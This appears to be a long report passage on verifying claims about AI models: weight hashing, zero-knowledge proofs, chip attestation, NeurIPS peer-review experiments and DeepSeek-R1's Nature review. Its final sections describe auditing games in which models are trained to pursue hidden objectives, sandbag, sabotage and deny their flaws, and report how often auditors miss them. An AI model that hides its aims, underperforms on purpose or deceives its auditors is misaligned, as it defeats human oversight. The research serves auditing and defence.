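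These replies seem strong for an insulin pump but weak for a general assistant. A world model for the cyberattack claim would have to cover the attackers, the software they target and whatever else the attackers know. If it were built on the cautious assumption that any technical answer could help an attacker, only a system that refused to discuss computers would pass. Experts would still have to decide whether the world model was good enough, so such a guarantee would need peer review as much as any safety case. According to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), there is also a theoretical limit, because any sound verification system will meet individual cases that contain too much information for it to settle, however much computing power it has.

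### Fingerprints for model weights

Auditors also ask narrower questions, such as whether the model on sale is the one they tested. They can use cryptography to answer some of these while the weights stay secret.

The simplest tool is a commitment. The developer runs the file of weights through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The developer then gives that number to the auditor. Changing a single weight would produce a different number, and nobody can work back from the number to the weights. If the developer later shows someone a file, that person can hash it and check whether the result matches the auditor's number.

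A matching hash proves that two files are identical. This assumes that nobody can construct two files with the same hash, which is a very safe assumption for SHA-256. It also assumes that the company is running the file it hashed, which is much less safe. Hashing takes negligible time. *NanoZK* (2026), which hashes the results of each layer of a model, reports about 192 microseconds per hash.

Developers can also commit to many values at once. They hash the values in pairs, then hash the hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Later they can reveal a single value and the few hashes that connect it to the final one, while the rest stays hidden. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses this for spot checks. A provider commits to every intermediate result of a model's run, and the checker inspects some at random. For Llama-2-7B, which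 has about 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds. Each check reveals a small part of the model, and a provider who cheated by altering very little could pass a single check.

### Proving that a stated model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "the model with this commitment, given this input, produced this output".

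The proof relies on a check that takes much less computation than the original work. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns, takes about 69 billion multiplications. To test a claim that the answer is C, the checker can pick a random column of numbers r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and see whether this equals C times r. That takes only about 50 million multiplications. If the random numbers come from a large enough range, a wrong C will almost certainly fail the check.

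In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker can't see the weights, so the two sides work with commitments:

1. The developer commits to the weights and converts the model's calculations into equations between whole numbers.
2. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate results.
3. The checker sends random challenges, which combine a huge number of equations into a few. If any equation is false, the combined ones almost certainly fail.
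4. The developer answers the challenges, with evidence that the answers agree with its commitments.

In many systems a hash function generates the challenges, so the developer can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve and that the software has no serious bugs. It may also concern a slightly different model from the one customers use. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so an auditor has to ask whether customers get that copy.

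Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a time of 803 seconds for a system called zkLLM to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate full pass for every token, but one pass can cover a finished text. zkLLM's pass covered about 2,000 tokens, so proving took roughly 0.4 seconds per token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) compared published systems and found proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Where developers reported a comparison, proving took about 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model. Checking a proof took milliseconds to seconds.

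*Sable* (2026) is near the bottom of that range on a 32-billion-parameter model. It needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a faster chip, but it does not yet hide the weights. A system called FlashProve hides them at a similar speed. Proving is far slower without graphics chips. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for 16 tokens on the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds on a larger one.

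*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the technique still needs research and development and that none of the four vendors it examined offered it. Proving every answer to every customer is out of reach, but an audit requires far fewer proofs. Suppose an auditor wants proof that a model gave the recorded answers to 10,000 test requests, at 500 tokens each. At the measured speeds of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, one machine would need between 28 hours and 52 days. That looks practical for a major release, although most frontier models are larger than the ones measured.

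Proving only part of each run takes even less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system in which the provider commits to its results and then proves a random sample of layers. The system has completed one run on a 70-billion-parameter model. If a provider had altered one of 80 layers and the checker sampled eight per request, each request would have a 10 per cent chance of exposing the change, and 30 requests would have a 96 per cent chance.

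### Evidence about training

Some claims are about how a developer trained a model, such as that it used only licensed books or added noise to protect people's data (differential privacy). In principle, a zero-knowledge proof can cover the entire training process. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a fairly small image classifier. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Proving that a developer had trained a model with differential privacy took around 100 hours on a practice dataset of small images.

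Liang and colleagues therefore prove how the finished model scores on a test instead. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how often it refuses dangerous requests. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test questions, then proves what the committed model scored on them. The developer can't adjust the model to suit the questions, because any change would break the commitment. If the auditor also keeps a record of every test, the developer can't run several tests and report only the best result.

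Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Checking took less than half a second. These figures are sums of the times for separate components, so a complete proof would take somewhat longer.

Testing how well a model predicts a private document gives only indirect evidence about its training data. A model that predicts the document suspiciously well was probably trained on it, but the developer may still have used the document even if the model predicts it badly. An auditor could also rerun parts of the training and compare the results, though that requires access to the data and a great deal of computing power. A proof about one model also can't show that the developer didn't train another.

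### Secure enclaves and signed reports from chips

A hardware attestation is a signed report that a chip produces to prove what is running in its secure enclave, an area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the program and the weights as it loads them, then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with that of the audited version.

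An attestation can cover things that a proof about the weights leaves out, including the filters around the model and the instructions it receives. It also requires much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the chip runs the model normally and the extra work is mostly encryption and a signature. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and two governments that distrust each other might not agree on one. The auditor also has to assume that nobody has extracted the key or found a flaw in the chip, though a company that owns the hardware has plenty of time to try.

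The highest assurance level proposed by Brundage and colleagues depends partly on records of this kind. The attestation also identifies only which program ran, and the chip will sign it even if the program contains a mistake.

### Testing whether the served model is the audited one

Without special hardware or help from the provider, an outsider can still send the same prompts to the public service and to a trusted copy of the audited model, then compare the answers. The answers will seldom match word for word, because models choose words partly at random, and small differences in how chips round numbers can change which word a model picks.

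If the audited model answers "yes" to a prompt 60 per cent of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 50 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 270 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the substitute, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the substitute said "yes" 59 per cent of the time, the tester would need about 26,000, because a gap one-tenth the size takes roughly 100 times as many answers. Using many different prompts helps, since the substitute is likely to differ clearly on some of them. Knowing the random numbers that the provider used also helps, because the tester can then predict most of the audited model's words.

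These tests cost little more than the answers themselves. They work only if the provider can't recognise the tester's requests and send only those to the audited model. They are good at catching a provider that has swapped in a much cheaper model, but poor at catching a small, deliberate change that affects only rare requests. An attestation would catch both, as long as the hardware wasn't compromised.

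### From identity to behaviour

An identity claim concerns one file or run, which a checker can compare with a fixed record. Claims about a model's history are harder to verify because the developer must have kept the right records at the time, and claims that something never happened are harder still. A claim about behaviour covers every request anyone might send, and theory shows that some hidden flaws can escape any feasible inspection.

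For the imaginary version 3.1, a developer could soon prove almost everything about an automated hacking test, including which weights were tested, that the auditor chose the questions after the weights were fixed, and what the score was. An attestation could also show that customers get the same weights with the same filters. But hardware can't verify what the students did in the trial with computer-science students, or how hard they tried, so an auditor would have to look at the records and talk to the people who ran the trial.

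## Experiments on peer review, and the review of AI research and models

A journal or conference sends peer reviewers a manuscript, usually with an appendix and sometimes with code. Reviewers seldom see the records of a trial or meet the people who ran it, and they hardly ever get the training data, the raw logs or the weights of a closed model. Most are unpaid and fit the work around their own research. They can still judge whether an experiment could support its conclusion and whether its comparison is fair. Two large experiments at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, measured how often such judgements agree.

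### Two committees, one paper

In 2014, the conference's two programme chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They returned to the results seven years later, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and did not tell the committees about it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compare the two years:

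| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Both rejected, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The 23 per cent disagreement rate covers all papers, most of which both committees rejected. In 2021, a paper that one committee had accepted had only a 49 per cent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15 per cent for a paper that one had rejected. A single acceptance is therefore real but weak evidence of what other experts would think.

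Some of the split decisions were close calls. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16 per cent if papers that a committee had marked as borderline count as agreements. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Discussion barely increased agreement, with the correlation between the two committees' average scores rising from 0.575 when authors first saw their reviews to 0.586 at the end.

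The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other 25, with only three in common. One flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other 22, again with only three in common. Random flagging would have produced less than one match on average, so the reviewers were not guessing, but a paper that one committee passed without comment could easily have faced an ethics review from the other.

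Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They treated each reviewer's score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general harshness or generosity + the reviewer's own view of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the remaining variation (1.27 out of 2.55) came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. In a simulation based on these figures, with three reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 63 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted. The real figure in 2014 was about half, but the difference was within the margin of error for so few papers. The larger 2021 sample also gave about half, so the simulation was probably too optimistic.

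Seven years later, reviewers' scores for the accepted 2014 papers had no significant correlation with how often other researchers cited them. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. Citations are a crude measure, and a correlation is harder to find among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high. But the pattern suggests using peer review of safety evidence mainly to reject bad arguments, and putting less weight on approval.

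Committees can also agree without being right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the longest reference lists. Conference committees choose papers for being new and interesting as well as sound, so these experiments don't measure how often reviewers miss a mistake.

In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported an experiment at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They put nine major errors, all visible in the text, into each of several manuscripts and sent them to more than 600 of the journal's reviewers. On the first manuscript the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine errors on average, and a short training course made little difference.

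### Errors that a manuscript does not show

Many errors in machine learning are in the code or the data. One common kind is data leakage, in which a model gets information during training that it would not have in real use. For example, a researcher might fill in missing values using the whole dataset and only then set part of it aside for testing. The model's test score is then too high, but the paper's description of the method may look normal.

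In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University published a survey of leakage in sciences that use machine learning. They found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also examined studies that predicted civil wars, four of which claimed that complex machine-learning models did much better than older statistical methods. All four had errors from leakage, and when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the advantage disappeared. The survey collected errors that somebody had already found, so it can't show what share of all papers have them.

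NeurIPS had tried to make such errors easier to find. In 2019 it asked authors to submit their code and to complete a checklist on how others could reproduce their results. About three-quarters of accepted papers came with code that year, compared with about half the year before. In 2021 the conference introduced a broader checklist that also covered transparency, ethics and effects on society. Authors fill in the checklist themselves, though, and code helps only if someone runs it. Few reviewers have time to do so, and hardly any have the computing power to retrain a large model.

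Language models have a similar leakage problem because they are trained on much of the public internet, which includes many of the questions developers later use to test them. A high score may partly reflect memorization. This was one of the problems that came up when a company submitted a leading language model to a journal.

### More papers and machine-written reviews

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and more than 21,000 in 2025. It already needed over 8,000 reviewers in 2021. When a field grows this fast, many reviewers are new to it, and all of them have a reason to use a chatbot for some of the work.

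Zou (2024), in *ChatGPT is transforming peer review*, wrote that AI was producing up to 17 per cent of reviews at major computer-science venues. The underlying research estimated the share of review text that AI had written or heavily changed, so the share of reviews written entirely by AI was probably lower. That share has since risen. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, classified about 21 per cent of some 75,000 reviews for another large conference, ICLR 2026, as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but even half that share would be large.

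According to Academica's *A call for guidelines on using ChatGPT in peer review responsibly*, Zou found that chatbot reviews often lacked depth and overlooked errors, and wanted journals to make reviewers disclose their use of AI. Today's models are far better than those of 2024 and may catch errors that a tired reviewer misses. But if many reviewers paste papers into the same few models, three reviews of a paper may provide only one independent opinion. And if the paper is about one of those models, the developer's own product is helping to judge the developer's claims.

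AI can also help reviewers who do their own reading. At ICLR 2025, Zou and other researchers ran a randomised trial covering about 20,000 reviews. An AI system read some of the reviews and privately suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism more specific. Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 27 per cent revised their reviews, adding about 80 words on average. Researchers who compared the versions without knowing which was which found the revised ones more informative. The trial did not test whether reviewers caught more errors, which matters most for safety claims.

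### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released its R1 model in January 2025 with a preprint, a paper that had not been peer reviewed. R1 solves mathematics and programming problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek taught it largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. R1 is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it.

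*Nature* published a revised version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *Nature* also released the referees' reports and the company's replies (Xinhua, *China's open-source model DeepSeek unveils AI black box, promotes transparency*, 2025), so readers can see what the referees asked for and received.

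The referees wanted to know more about safety, including how easily someone could turn R1 into a dangerous model. They also worried that the training data contained test questions. In response, DeepSeek explained its training data and methods more fully, added a long safety report and toned down language that made the model sound human.

The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains much of the new detail. DeepSeek says it kept leaked test questions out of the training data by deleting any text that shared a run of ten consecutive words or word fragments with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. The company admits that the filter can't catch reworded questions, and that R1's scores on tests published before 2024 may therefore be too high. It also tested the model on newer questions. Outsiders can now tell which scores to distrust,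 which the January version had not made clear.

### The $294,000 figure

The most widely reported addition was the cost of training. DeepSeek listed the time it had used on H800 chips, a type that Nvidia made for the Chinese market:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
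| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Readers can check part of this. DeepSeek reports that it used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which gives the chip-hours in the table. The $2 price is an assumed rental rate, which readers can replace if they think it is too low. But confirming that the chips ran for that long would require the company's computing records, which an auditor might see but a referee doesn't.

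The figure is also easy to misread because it leaves out the cost of V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. Scientific American puts that cost at about $6 million, which would make the $294,000 less than 5 per cent of the total. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The table also omits early experiments on a smaller model. Although peer review made the claim more precise and DeepSeek stated what the figure covered, the subheading of the Scientific American article still gave $300,000 as the cost of making the whole model.

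### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

Press reports in January 2025 said that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The referees raised this, and DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. According to the supplement to the *Nature* article, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, V3's base version was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have gained some of their knowledge indirectly.

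Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the denial was as convincing as any in a published paper. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure of it. But he pointed out that other laboratories' results with DeepSeek's method suggested it worked well enough without OpenAI's outputs.

Those replications are probably the best evidence from the episode, and they were possible because DeepSeek had described its method in detail. They show that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but confirming that it didn't would require searching the training data, of which DeepSeek has released only samples. Referees had to either trust the company or leave the question open, as with most claims that something never happened.

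### What the safety report covers

Guo and colleagues rate R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024. They rate it as superior when R1 runs with DeepSeek's "risk control system", in which a model checks answers against a list of safety standards. DeepSeek uses this system in its own service. But people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy without such a filter gets only the moderate level of safety. Guo and colleagues also warn that further training could undo the model's built-in protections. The article is clear about all this, but a reader who remembers only that R1 "passed peer review" could wrongly assume that the superior rating applies to R1 without the filter.

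The referees were also reading about a model that DeepSeek had already updated. *Positive sentiments in early academic literature on DeepSeek* records that the company released a new version, R1-0528, in May 2025. About two weeks after the article appeared, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In these tests, malicious instructions were 12 times more likely to take control of software agents running R1-0528 than of agents running American models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests when testers used tricks to get around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

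The evaluation had a political side, and the commerce secretary presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". It doesn't refute the *Nature* article, because it covered a later version of R1, different attacks and newer competitors. But a company deciding whether to build an agent on R1 in October 2025 would have learned more from the government's tests than from *Nature*'s acceptance of the paper.

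### *Nature*'s argument and its critics

In an editorial, *Nature* urged other companies to submit their models for peer review. It described AI as an industry in which "unverified claims and hype are all too often the norm", and argued that independent referees stop developers from choosing tests that flatter their models. The R1 case supports this up to a point. Referees got a company to disclose information it had left out eight months earlier. They had no legal power to demand it, but they had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to publish in a famous journal. That leverage would be weaker with a company that doesn't care about journals or values its secrets more than the prestige.

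One critic published a commentary on the DeepSeek paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and explained the reasons in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The critic praises DeepSeek's technical work but objects that the paper gives the number of mathematics problems without saying exactly where the data came from, how the company collected it or who owns it. The critic also faults the paper for ignoring who is responsible when the model does harm, and for relying on static safety tests when real attackers keep changing their methods. The complaint about data seems the strongest, because without the sources nobody can investigate bias, copyright or copying from OpenAI. The complaint about responsibility is a fair comment on the industry, but a scientific paper may be the wrong place to settle the question.

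Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, was one of the referees. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, he praises the company's openness but doubts its account of what the model learned. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers (and for putting its reasoning in the required format), so the training also reinforced any mistaken steps that came before a correct answer. In his view, the text of those steps need not show how the model works. He adds that a fixed set of questions can't show whether a model is reasoning or recalling answers from memory.

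The published article still describes an "aha moment", in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero stops and reconsiders its approach, even though the referees had asked for less human language. *Nature* published the paper with one referee unconvinced by part of the interpretation. Such disagreement is normal in science, where publication often starts debate, but it becomes a problem when a buyer or regulator treats publication as certification.

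### Delays and conflicts of interest

Few frontier developers appear to have followed DeepSeek's example. *Nature* published a paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaProof in November 2025, but that system only proves mathematical theorems, and its results are much easier to check than those of a general-purpose model.

Time is one obstacle to peer review of AI models. The R1 paper took about eight months to go from preprint to publication, and DeepSeek had updated the model after four. Conferences are faster, but in 2021 NeurIPS still took four months from the submission deadline to the decisions. If a company releases a new model every few months, each one could be replaced before reviewers reach a decision on it. Peer review is better suited to things that change more slowly, such as training methods or tests for dangerous abilities.

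System cards avoid the delay of peer review because developers publish them on release day and don't need an independent referee's approval. They contain much of the evidence that governments and customers rely on, and some are more than 200 pages long. Outsiders read them closely and post criticisms, but the developer has no duty to answer, whereas an author who ignores a referee risks having the paper rejected.

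Finding referees is also hard. Many of the people who know best how to train or test a frontier model work for a company that builds one. Conferences generally bar reviewers from judging papers by their colleagues or recent co-authors, but not papers by a rival firm. A rival's employee might be too harsh, or too lenient in the hope of the same treatment later, and could learn something useful from the manuscript. Academics have fewer conflicts of interest, though many depend on AI companies for funding, computing power or access to models.

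### Faster forms of review

Reviewers could publish their opinions without accepting or rejecting the work. The biology journal eLife has worked this way since 2023. Its editors choose which papers to review, and the journal posts the reviews beside each paper with a short assessment of how strong the evidence is. If system cards were reviewed this way, readers would get several signed or anonymous reviews within a few weeks of release, along with the developer's replies. The NeurIPS experiments support this approach, because half of all acceptances depended on which committee a paper was assigned to, and a reader who sees three reviews can see where they disagree. The reviews would have to name each reviewer's employer, or at least the type of employer, and someone would have to pay for them, because volunteers are unlikely to keep up with 200-page documents.

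Open review can't cover evidence that would help attackers. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a confidential panel, which would review some of that evidence. Companies can also give one outside group privileged access, as Anthropic did when METR reviewed its risk reports. The critic of the R1 paper wants a standard template for describing training data, ethics reviewers from several disciplines, and independent audits. The template looks the easiest to adopt, since a developer could fill in most of it once and revise it for each model.

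Reviewing the plan for a test before anyone runs it would save the most time at release. Some journals do this with "registered reports", accepting a study based on its question and methods and publishing it whatever the result. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis tested in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. A gap that large suggests that many disappointing results otherwise go unpublished, although researchers may also choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports.

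An AI developer could submit its test plan, including the threshold for concern, months before the model was ready, and use the same approved plan for several models. In the imaginary cyberattack trial, reviewers could have questioned the choice of students and the five-point threshold while there was still time to change them.

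## Experiments in which auditors search models for planted flaws

Sara Schroter's team could count the errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed because it had inserted them in the manuscripts. AI researchers test auditors in much the same way. One group trains a model to have a particular flaw. A second group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, investigates the model and reports what it thinks is wrong, and the first group marks the report. When an ordinary audit finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model was sound or the auditor missed something. Because the first group knows what the flaw is, it can measure how good the auditor is.

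### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of this kind with four teams of researchers. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second AI system meant to score answers as human judges would. The chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving good answers. The organisers invented 52 such mistakes, including giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these mistakes and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited others too, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model. The organisers then trained it not to admit to this aim.

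All four teams could question the model, and three also got a representative sample of its training data. After the teams had explored freely, the organisers told each one about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and which other behaviours, if any, had the same cause. The teams chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own character, and wrote the opening words of its answers for it. Some used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

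The three teams with training data found the cause and identified the 52 mistakes, but the team without it failed. In the best team, one researcher found the crucial training documents after 90 minutes.

That researcher had searched the model's internal features for signs of bad behaviour. At first the organisers thought the method had extracted something the model was hiding, but they later found that simply searching the training data for text about badly behaved AI worked just as well. The autoencoder did better when an auditor started from a specific odd behaviour, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette turned up only recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote its recipe were about reward models' mistakes. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

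This result fits the argument that auditors need more than a model's outputs, but four teams is a small sample. Even if access had made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team without the data. Anthropic also warns that a real flaw may not come with a small set of documents that explains it.

### Automated auditors

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but a software agent can start afresh as often as the researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same puzzle in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

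Two other agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of probing conversations that revealed seven out of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to find them. The researchers had developed the first agent on the same puzzle they used to score it, so its results may overstate its ability.

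Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) revisited the problem with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Without access to any training data, an automated auditor using this tool found the hidden objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent using other interpretability tools. These low rates suggest that the human team without data had faced a very hard task.

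### Success by kind of tool and kind of flaw

Testing an auditing method on one planted flaw can't show whether it works on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by planting each of 14 flaws in four different ways. They trained every model not to admit its flaw when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

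| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Bulk text completion: the model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Bulk user sampling: the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Bulk prefilling: the tool supplies the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Petri: an agent acts out 106 prepared scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: the tool adjusts internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

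The three best tools need more control over the model than a chat window gives, but they don't look inside it. Each uses a second model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs with plain text completion, for example, the agent never used the tool.

Honesty steering made the agent's audits worse, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them. An auditor can therefore do worse with more access if the extra evidence is misleading.

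The averages hide large differences between flaws:

| Planted flaw | Found with ordinary chat | Found with another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
| Casts doubt on AI regulation, in one version of the model | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 (bulk text completion) |

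Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in ordinary answers. An agent that could only chat almost always missed another flaw, in which the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. When the agent could sample user messages from the model in bulk, it found this flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept writing messages from imaginary Anthropic staff.

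How the researchers planted a flaw affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Across all tools, the agent's average success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned their flaw from documents describing it. It was 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against admitting the flaw. On those models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

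Newer tools get a model to describe its own flaws. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. The add-on can then be attached to a new model derived from the same base, and makes that model report what it has learned. An agent with this add-on succeeded on 59 per cent of AuditBench attempts, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool. This comparison appears to predate a correction to the benchmark. The best earlier tool now scores 58.0 per cent, so the lead may be only about one percentage point.

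In November, Google DeepMind researchers improved the add-on by also training it on blends of the flawed models. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) measure the share of a model's answers that correctly describe its flaw, which is stricter than requiring at least one correct guess in ten. Their method raised this share by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15 per cent to 20, but the gain was less than half a point on the hardest of four groups of models.

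### Telling flawed models from sound ones

Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a flaw in a model without one. Two smaller experiments included models without planted flaws.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. The institute gave a team of three or four auditors two sandbagging models and three sound ones with harmless oddities that could arouse suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three sound models. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they judged two correctly, slightly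 fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model. Retraining restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

Shenoy and colleagues later applied their add-on to the same two sandbaggers, which then described themselves as sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of answers. Models with other flaws falsely did so in 15.8 per cent. An auditor could treat such an admission as a reason to investigate further, but not as proof.

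Anthropic got a much better result from a shortened version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two without that training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to reach a verdict. He classified all five models correctly.

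The agent's own summary caught only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left out the evidence when it condensed thousands of these notes into one report. The human found the sabotage by reading the most suspicious transcripts. But the saboteurs had no training in hiding their sabotage, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic. So the experiment shows that the audit can catch a careless saboteur. Anthropic was also testing its own procedure with its own auditor.

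### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internals, and interpretability tools can sometimes detect the change. A flaw that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model. The auditors also usually know there is a flaw to find, so they keep looking after a real auditor would have stopped.

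In other ways the experiments may be too hard. Developers don't normally train a model to deny its faults. The UK institute's red team trained sandbagging directly into its models, so auditors could not find plans to sandbag in the models' written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that had to work out its own strategy might reveal it there.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested whether the way a flaw is planted affects the audit. They trained medical models to let a patient's race, sex or age bias their answers, then had an AI auditor investigate 163 of them. The auditor found racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. Interpretability tools detected more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of the sex bias in models that had stayed better at general conversation. No simple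 correction can therefore turn a detection rate for planted flaws into one for natural flaws.

Experimenters can be wrong about which flaws their models have. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models were inventing replies from the user, because an average of 11 per cent of the examples in one part of the training data had the wrong speaker. They fixed the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. They also left the base model's existing quirks in place, so an agent that reported a real problem could still fail for not naming the planted one.

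### Models that recognise a test

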